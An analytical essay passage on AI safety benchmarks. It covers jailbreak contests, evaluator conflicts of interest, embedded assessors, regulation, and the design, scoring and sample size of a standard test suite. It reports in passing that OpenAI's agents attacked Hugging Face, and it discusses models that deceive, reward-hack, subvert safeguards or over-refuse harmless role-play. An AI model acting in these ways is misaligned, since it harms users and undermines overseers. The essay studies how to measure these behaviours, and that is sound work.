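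Gray Swan also runs public contests, which supply attacks for its tests. In the latest, held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so a company's reputation can't have affected their choices much. Only 1,179 people succeeded, averaging about 133 successes each. Many of the 157,308 successes probably repeat a trick that had already worked, so they represent far fewer distinct weaknesses.

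### Conflicts of interest

Gray Swan ranks companies that are also potential customers. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a Gray Swan sales page, offers model developers outside findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". OpenAI already cites Gray Swan's tests, and in 2024 it appointed Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, to its board.

According to iAfrica, the company says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also publishes an independence policy and a log of changes, provides a way to report errors, and lets anyone reuse its charts and data. These measures are useful, but the test items are private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests and have to trust the company that ran them.

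NVIDIA's part in the tracker is an obvious reason for suspicion, but its Nemotron model came last on prompt injection and was the easiest to break in the November contest. That is decent evidence that NVIDIA didn't use its role to get good scores. It could still have influenced which risks the tests cover, because it helped write 12 of the 17.

A more direct problem is that Gray Swan is apparently now scoring its own product on its own private test. The changelog entry for 2 December adds prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", and Cygnet is Gray Swan's line of hardened models. The same entry adds a credit to Meta, another model developer, on the reward hacking benchmark.

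NVIDIA has a similar double role elsewhere. On the day the tracker launched, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of risk definitions, tests and further-training methods that it developed with Microsoft and other companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis has built the same risk definitions into its safety index. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how Scale AI used further training to make NVIDIA's Nemotron models safer in four of those risk areas. Training a model to be safer is good, but NVIDIA helped choose the categories in which an outside firm ranks its models and has been training for those categories, which rivals may not have done.

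The other suites have conflicts of interest too. MLCommons depends on members that include companies whose models it tests. Chen and colleagues included their own attack and judging method in TeleAI-Safety. HELM Safety's developers have the least obvious commercial interest in the results, but its questions are the oldest.

### Shared software is not a shared test

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, in May 2024. A tester supplies the test cases, a "solver" that sets how the model receives each task and which tools it can use, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Inspect then runs the model and keeps a log. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains ready-made versions of many published tests, including AgentHarm.

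Inspect saves a lot of work and removes some accidental differences between laboratories. If two teams get different results, they can compare code and logs to find out why. But Inspect doesn't determine what anyone tests. Two teams could both use HarmBench and Inspect and still get success rates that aren't comparable, because they chose different judges or numbers of attempts.

An agreed set of tests depends on decisions that people have to make, such as which threats to include, how many attempts the attacker gets and which judge's verdict is final. MLCommons has kept its software separate from its benchmark from the beginning. Anyone can download the software, ModelBench, while the benchmark consists of the hazard definitions, prompts and grading rules. TeleAI-Safety offers both under one name, which makes it easier to assume that anyone who used the tool also followed the standard.

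### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators can usually run a suite only on the models and settings that a company makes available. In 2026, two companies began letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. The team will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic's models or practices, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

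OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and the company then published principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, these include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors:

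| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
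| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. They matter because readers can discount a reassuring report if they know evidence is missing.

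Critics doubt that this is what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation.

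Time is another limit. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, describes an earlier investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one researcher described as often wrong or overconfident. Four months should allow a much better job.

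Even good embedded evaluations won't replace a shared suite. OpenAI's four assessors differ in their questions, access and time, and METR's terms at Anthropic differ from its terms at OpenAI. Their reports may reveal a fault that no benchmark would find, but they won't show which company's model resists prompt injection better. Transluce's project comes closest to supporting a common standard, because it checks whether a company's tests measure what they are supposed to.

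The evaluators have financial ties of their own. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These were unrestricted donations, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. The figures are uncomfortable, since Transluce is now assessing OpenAI with money from the staff of OpenAI's main rival, but they are more informative than a general assurance of independence.

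Transluce wrote the policy to fit AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between the forum's members, AI companies and a small group of donors. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), finds gaps in AEF-1. For instance, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers, and no rule expressly stops a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The most convincing objection is that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even without being paid. A disclosure rule can't remove that incentive while companies choose their own evaluators.

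### What official bodies require

No major government appears to require developers to run a particular safety suite. In the US, the main national commitment is voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its embedded assessments are partly meant to keep that pledge, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks recommends testing methods but no particular test. California went further in 2025 with SB 53, a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they used outside evaluators.

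The strongest legal wording is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". By default, this class includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to conduct and document adversarial tests and evaluate the models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", though the Act doesn't name the protocols.

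A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the law. It calls for qualified independent evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. A developer can therefore satisfy the code with tests that no competitor uses. The law is written as if standard protocols exist, but the field has not yet agreed on any.

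International standards mostly concern process. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a company can be certified without reaching any particular score on a jailbreak test. ISO and IEC have a separate series on testing AI, 42119, which covers methods but sets no pass mark. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly specifies what evaluators should record but leaves the choice of tests to them.

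### What none of the suites covers

All four suites focus on models that write text or act through tools. None appears to have a test for image generators, cloned voices or video, so anyone comparing those products must rely on one-off studies such as the January 2026 report by Ma and colleagues. The suites also don't test what happens when someone poisons a model's training data or retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. This second gap matters for a tracker that ranks open models such as Nemotron, because users can download and retrain them.

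The tracker has risk areas for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear or radiological ones, which FAR.AI's leaderboard includes. The tracker also measures excessive token use, though that isn't the same as testing whether an attacker can run up the bill on purpose.

The suites also lack results for some models on some benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra has results on 16 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Sol has results on nine and Gemini 4 Neon on only eight. A customer choosing between Sol and Neon might find few benchmarks with results for both, even though the same company tested both models.

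No suite gives every model the same adaptive attacker with the same published budget. TeleAI-Safety includes an adaptive attacker but does not require a single configuration, and the tracker fixes the number of prompt injection attempts but does not equalise the effort behind each one. None of the four suites is known to test whether an agent copies a teammate that cheats.

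## What a standard suite would need to cover

The faults of current tests translate fairly directly into requirements for a better suite. Yu and colleagues draw ten recommendations from their review of 210 safety benchmarks:

| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Cover more risks | State what the benchmark leaves out; search for new risks; treat known machine-learning failures, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems |
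| Quantify risk | Adjust failure rates for how often people make such requests; justify severity scales; report uncertainty |
| Measure the right thing | Define each harm and say whose values the definition reflects; record versions and settings; base tests on real use; revise the benchmark with the people it concerns |

They break their recommendations down into a checklist of 37 items and rate the effort each one takes. Better reporting takes little effort. The high-effort items are tracking how often real users make each kind of request and asking affected communities whether the test scenarios match the harms they experience. The recommendations are for designers of individual benchmarks, so they don't answer some questions that arise only when many laboratories share a suite, such as how large an attack budget everyone should use.

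### What to test

A suite should start with a list of the threats it covers and the ones it leaves out, because nobody can check a claim of broad coverage without one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark meant for purchasing, release decisions or regulation needs a stated reason for including or excluding each attack and each kind of harm. The benchmark, which succeeds version 0.5, sorts jailbreaks into eight categories and has at least one attack in each. Because the categories are listed, readers can see that one has no reported results, owing to a limitation in the automated judge.

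*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the grid of four targets and six techniques from its coverage audit. A designer would choose cells, pick attack types within them, write the tests, and publish which cells remain untested. This takes little effort, but any list of attacks steers attention towards known threats. Yu and colleagues would therefore add a way of finding new ones, such as automated search or a portal where outsiders submit attacks and get credit. Somebody has to check the submissions, so this takes more work than the list.

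A suite that covers the whole field needs separate modules for language models, vision-language models, image generators, agents, and speech and video, each with its own threats and judge. *Safety at Scale* suggests making open-ended behaviour easier to score by limiting the model to a finite set of actions, as some agent tests do. This would help with agents but not with image generators. Building all the modules could take years, so it would be better to release each one when it is ready.

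More languages and longer conversations multiply the work. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts for each language it supports. The leading models now do about equally well in many languages on at least one older test, so running a full test in every language may waste money. A sample of 60 requests per language would be a reasonable start, because 60 results without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 5%. Testers could then run the full test in any language where failures appeared. Slowing saturation is not a good reason to add languages, though. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation among multilingual benchmarks, but those were also 16 months younger on average.

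A standard suite should include long conversations to test for harms that build up gradually, such as manipulation. The simulated user's messages depend on the model's replies, so two models soon receive different messages. The suite can still give them roughly the same test by holding constant the user's goal, the program that plays the user, and the number of turns.

Customers use a model together with its filters, so the suite has to test them together. It should also test the model alone, because filters can fail. Maple and colleagues treat the system they test as a black box, so they can run the same benchmark on a model with or without filters, though their first results cover only eight open-weight models.

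Outsiders usually can't switch off the filters on commercial models. The survey *Safety at Scale* points out that these filters stop many attacks from reaching the model, so ordinary tests reveal little about how the model itself would respond. It proposes that companies give researchers separate access through a dedicated safety API. Attackers also want unfiltered access, so companies would have to vet the testers, as some already do for their less restricted models. A company could also give researchers a safer model than the one it gives the public. Testers could check for this by sending the same requests through both the safety API and the public service with the filters on.

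### How to score it

Pass-or-fail rates don't measure severity. Yu and colleagues want designers to base severity levels on an existing framework, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software flaws or the Abbreviated Injury Scale for trauma. *Safety at Scale* also calls for measuring how well a model recovers after a malicious input. Both need expert time, and people may agree less about degrees of harm than about whether a response is unsafe at all. When nine reviewers judged the same 40 responses for MLCommons, their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict (1 would be perfect), but only 0.54 for how far a response legitimised the harm and 0.63 for how far it enabled the harm. A suite could keep the pass-or-fail rate as its main result and report severity scores beside it, along with how closely reviewers agreed.

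Harmful requests also need harmless counterparts, like those in XSTest, to catch over-refusal. The MLCommons results suggest that some of these should look like jailbreaks. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain words. They may have recognised the jailbreak, failed to understand the altered request, or replied in a code that the judge couldn't read. Disguising a harmless question in the same way would help to separate these explanations. A model that refuses is probably reacting to the disguise, while one that answers sensibly can read it. Honest users rarely write in code, so refusing coded requests may do them little harm, but many do ask for role-play. Attacks based on role-play and templates were the most successful category, with an average unsafe rate of 35.7%. A developer could lower that rate by making the model refuse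 role-play in general, and the suite would detect this only if it included harmless role-play requests.

The suite needs adaptive attacks because fixed prompts can make a weak defence look excellent. *Safety at Scale* suggests treating the test as a two-player game in which one model learns to attack another. For a fair comparison, every model would have to face the same attacker with the same budget. For jailbreaks, that budget could be measured in attempts per request. For attacks that run up a service's costs, Iyer and colleagues suggest measuring it in queries per minute and recording the tokens, delay and cost of each request. Maintainers would also have to replace the standard attacker from time to time and state which version each score refers to.

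Error bars are the cheapest improvement. Yu and colleagues rate confidence intervals as low effort, and they ask designers to write "observed rate" instead of "probability" unless the figure has been calibrated against real use. But an ordinary confidence interval only allows for luck in the choice of prompts, and the judge's mistakes can matter more. The judge that Maple and colleagues used passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses in their checks and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If testers know these error rates, they can in principle correct a score by rearranging the earlier formula for the observed rate. With $r$ for the reported failure rate, and $s$ and $f$ again for the shares of unsafe and safe responses that the judge flags, the true rate is

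$$t = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

The benchmark's overall unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%. With $s$ = 0.836 and $f$ = 0.379, the formula gives an impossible true rate of −42%. The judge must have had a much lower false-alarm rate across the whole benchmark than in the checks, probably because the responses people labelled were harder to judge than average. The published error rates are therefore a reason to be cautious about the scores, but they cannot be used to correct them.

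A suite should check its judge on a random sample of the responses it scores. A very safe model produces hardly any unsafe responses, so testers would need to label a large sample to find out how many the judge misses. This labeling is probably the most expensive part of producing accurate error bars.

Maple and colleagues decided not to publish each model's results for individual harms until they can attach proper margins of error. That seems right, because with only 24 requests per harm, the upper limit on a model's failure rate would be about 12% even if the judge were perfect and found no failures.

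### How many trials it would take

The grid gives a rough idea of the suite's size. Suppose testers want to show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1% in each of the 24 cells. By the earlier $3/n$ rule, each cell needs about 300 clean, independent trials. If the attacker gets ten attempts per trial, the totals are

$$24 \times 300 = 7{,}200 \text{ trials}, \qquad 7{,}200 \times 10 = 72{,}000 \text{ runs per model}.$$

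A trial is clean only if all ten attempts fail, so the 1% limit applies to failure within ten attempts.

A well-funded organisation could run 7,200 test cases, since AILuminate's official test already has 12,000 prompts. Writing that many different cases may be harder. Rewording existing requests doesn't help much. Maple and colleagues applied many jailbreaks to their 24 requests per harm, which produced many prompts but still only 24 underlying requests per harm.

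The estimate is also a minimum. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every cell, a tenth of the 1% limit, would fail about seven of the 7,200 trials and have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all 24 cells without a failure. Allowing two failures per cell would require about 630 trials per cell to support the same 1% limit, or roughly 15,000 in all, and this model would still pass every cell only about half the time.

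The judge would also have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, the 72,000 runs would produce 72 false alarms, or three per cell, and people would have to check every flagged response. The limit for each kind of harm would also be looser than the 1% limit for a whole cell. If a cell's 300 trials covered 12 kinds of harm equally, each would get 25 trials, enough to support a limit of only about 11%.

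Some cells could do with far fewer trials. The table shows one possible plan for an agent whose weights the developer keeps private.

| Cells | Number | Trials in each | Limit after a clean result | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known attack types | 4 | 30 | About 10% | 120 |
| Disrupted service | 5 | 60 | About 5% | 300 |
| Model internals | 2 | 60 | About 5% | 120 |
| All others | 13 | 300 | About 1% | 3,900 |
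| Total | 24 | | | 4,440 |

At ten attempts per trial, this comes to 44,400 runs, 38% fewer than before. Iyer and colleagues found no attack types for five cells, but one of these cells, stealing information through planted content, needs full testing because existing agent benchmarks have hundreds of such cases. Attacks on model internals are less of a threat when outsiders can't get the weights, though a few, such as inferring what was in the training data, may need only queries. Tests of disrupted service measure how much disruption each trial causes, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

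Iyer and colleagues would probably object to testing service disruption with so few trials. They consider such disruption potentially very serious because an attacker can run up unlimited costs, and they warn against judging a threat's importance by how much research exists on it. A hospital that depends on the service should keep the full 300 trials.

Yu and colleagues mention another option, which is to sample requests in proportion to how often people make them. This would make an overall average easier to interpret, but it is a bad way to find rare and severe harms. Self-harm makes up about 0.05% of the real conversations that Yu and colleagues use as a guide, so a test of 7,200 requests would include about four on self-harm. Testers would do better to sample by severity and use frequency only to weight the results afterwards.

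Running the full 72,000 with and without filters, in five languages, would take 720,000 runs per model, before adding image generators or long agent tasks. Most combinations would therefore have to get small samples, and a pilot can show where small samples would affect the results least. Maple and colleagues call their first full version a "design study", meaning it estimates how much each part of the procedure adds to the variation in results. For example, human labels seemed to vary more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who labelled it, so they concluded that people should label responses from a wider range of models.

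### Keeping the suite useful

Readers can't interpret a change in a score unless they know what else changed. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the access date, the model's settings and system prompt, the judge's version and the random seeds, which takes little effort. Comparing different versions of the suite is harder. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller rise is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. For the three smallest models in version 1.0, the rise was still about 21 points.

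Maintainers could make scores from two versions of the suite comparable by running both on the same few reference models. Open-weight models are best for this because their developers can't change or withdraw a saved copy. As the leading models improve, though, the old reference models will become less useful for comparing how the two versions score the most capable models.

The suite also needs new test cases, because models may have trained on the old ones. *Safety at Scale* proposes that researchers release the "seeds" of a dataset and the procedure for generating test cases, instead of the cases themselves. Each tester could then generate new cases of the same kind. Akhtar and colleagues suggest refreshing benchmarks regularly and rotating hidden subsets.

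Publishing the procedure would let a developer use it to generate unlimited training data. Two batches may also differ in difficulty, which the reference models could help detect. If a language model writes the cases, its tendencies may bias the test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores 26 benchmarks on how well they guard against known faults, lists prompts written by language models as one of those faults. Having people check each batch would reduce the problem but remove some of the savings.

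A standard suite would need a way to decide which tests to admit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a simple check in which a person reads about 25 test items and 25 model responses. The labels must be right, the test must differ from others of the same failure, and the responses must show the intended behaviour rather than confusion about the task. The test must also run in about half an hour or have a faithful substitute that does. The first three rules would suit a standard suite well, but the time limit would rule out most adaptive attacks. Twenty-five items is also a rather small sample, since a test with 10% of its labels wrong would have about a 7% chance of showing no errors in the sample.

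A standard suite also needs rules for retiring tests. Li and colleagues, who interviewed benchmark developers, found no established norms for retiring a safety benchmark, whereas software has version numbers and phase-out notices. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes criteria for full and partial retirement. Akhtar and colleagues would have designers set the rule at the start, which is sensible because people who have spent years on a test may be slow to admit that it no longer works. For example, a test could stop counting toward the main score once the top five models are statistically indistinguishable in two successive rounds. A saturated test can still catch a sudden decline, so partial retirement will often be better than dropping it. Testers would keep running the test but stop using it to rank models.

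This upkeep costs money every year, and four of the five developers interviewed had never updated their benchmarks after publication. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST collect information on who uses each benchmark and share it with the developers. That would give developers a reason to maintain their benchmarks, but the suite would still need permanent staff.

### Conflicts that no design removes

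It is hard to keep a suite's scores comparable across years while also keeping its items out of training data. If maintainers never change the items, scores stay comparable, but models may have learned the test. Replacing all the items avoids this problem, but then nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects safer models or easier items. Maintainers can compromise by keeping some old items, but those are the most likely to leak.

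Publishing the details of a benchmark lets outsiders check it but also makes it easier for developers to game. JailbreakBench requires researchers to publish their attacks. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and the names of the models that make up its judge, since a developer could train a model to satisfy the judge instead of the safety standard. It publishes the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, and keeps the full records for authorised auditors. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* notes that easy access to test data, which another rating scheme rewards, is in "direct tension" with keeping a benchmark useful for long. Giving auditors access to the full records reduces this tension, but everyone else has to trust the auditors.

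Results can be sensitive too. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish individual models' results on weapons of mass harm, because an attacker could use them to find the weakest model. Child-safety experts advised that individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future releases.

A single score is easy to use but hides a model's weaknesses, while a profile of 24 rates lets each company advertise its best ones. Grading a model by its worst cell is a possible compromise, but the grade would depend partly on bad luck. If a model's true failure rate were exactly 1% in all 24 cells, its worst cell would typically show about seven failures in 300 trials, or 2.3%. For most buyers, a profile with error bars and a few minimum requirements would be more useful than a single average or a worst-cell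 grade.

### The case against a standard suite

Developers will train their models to pass any test that matters. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues said that a measure goes bad once people have used it often enough. Hiding test items and changing them over time reduces the problem. Training a model to resist every attack in the suite does make users safer from those attacks. The harm comes when the score rises without any improvement in resistance to other attacks. Maintainers could measure this by withholding a few attack types entirely and comparing each model's results on those with its results on the published types. The withheld attacks will eventually leak too, so maintainers would have to keep finding new ones.

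More worryingly, people may mistake a pass for proof of safety. Yu and colleagues and *Safety at Scale* both warn of a false sense of security. The easiest remedy is to list the suite's omissions next to the score, though buyers may not read them. Yu and colleagues also suggest a safety margin like the ones engineers use. A company that measured a 1% failure rate might plan for 5% in use, to allow for attacks and situations the test left out, but nobody yet knows how large the margin should be.

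Some researchers doubt that such calculations suit AI. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's argument that AI failures come from complex interactions between people and systems rather than from parts that break at random, so even a well-calibrated failure rate could falsely reassure people. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers treat risk estimates as incomplete but still use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest dangers. This reply is only partly convincing, because those industries can check their estimates against long accident records, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. It does support using a suite to compare models and find weak ones, which is a more modest goal than certifying that a model is safe.

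The most serious objection to a standard suite is that harm depends on context. Whether a sentence is hate speech can depend on who says it to whom. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, so a majority vote could override the view of the people most at risk. Li and colleagues conclude that a standard imposed from above will be hard to sustain. They favour starting from a clear theory and revising the test with feedback from each setting where people use the model.

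They still want to keep public benchmarks, which they describe as complementary to companies' internal tests. A standard suite could cover the threats that nearly everyone agrees on, such as stolen data, hijacked agents and help with mass-casualty weapons, and leave the rest to local tests. A school and a hospital would then start from the same core results, and each would add tests based on its own view of a good answer to a frightened teenager or a confused patient.
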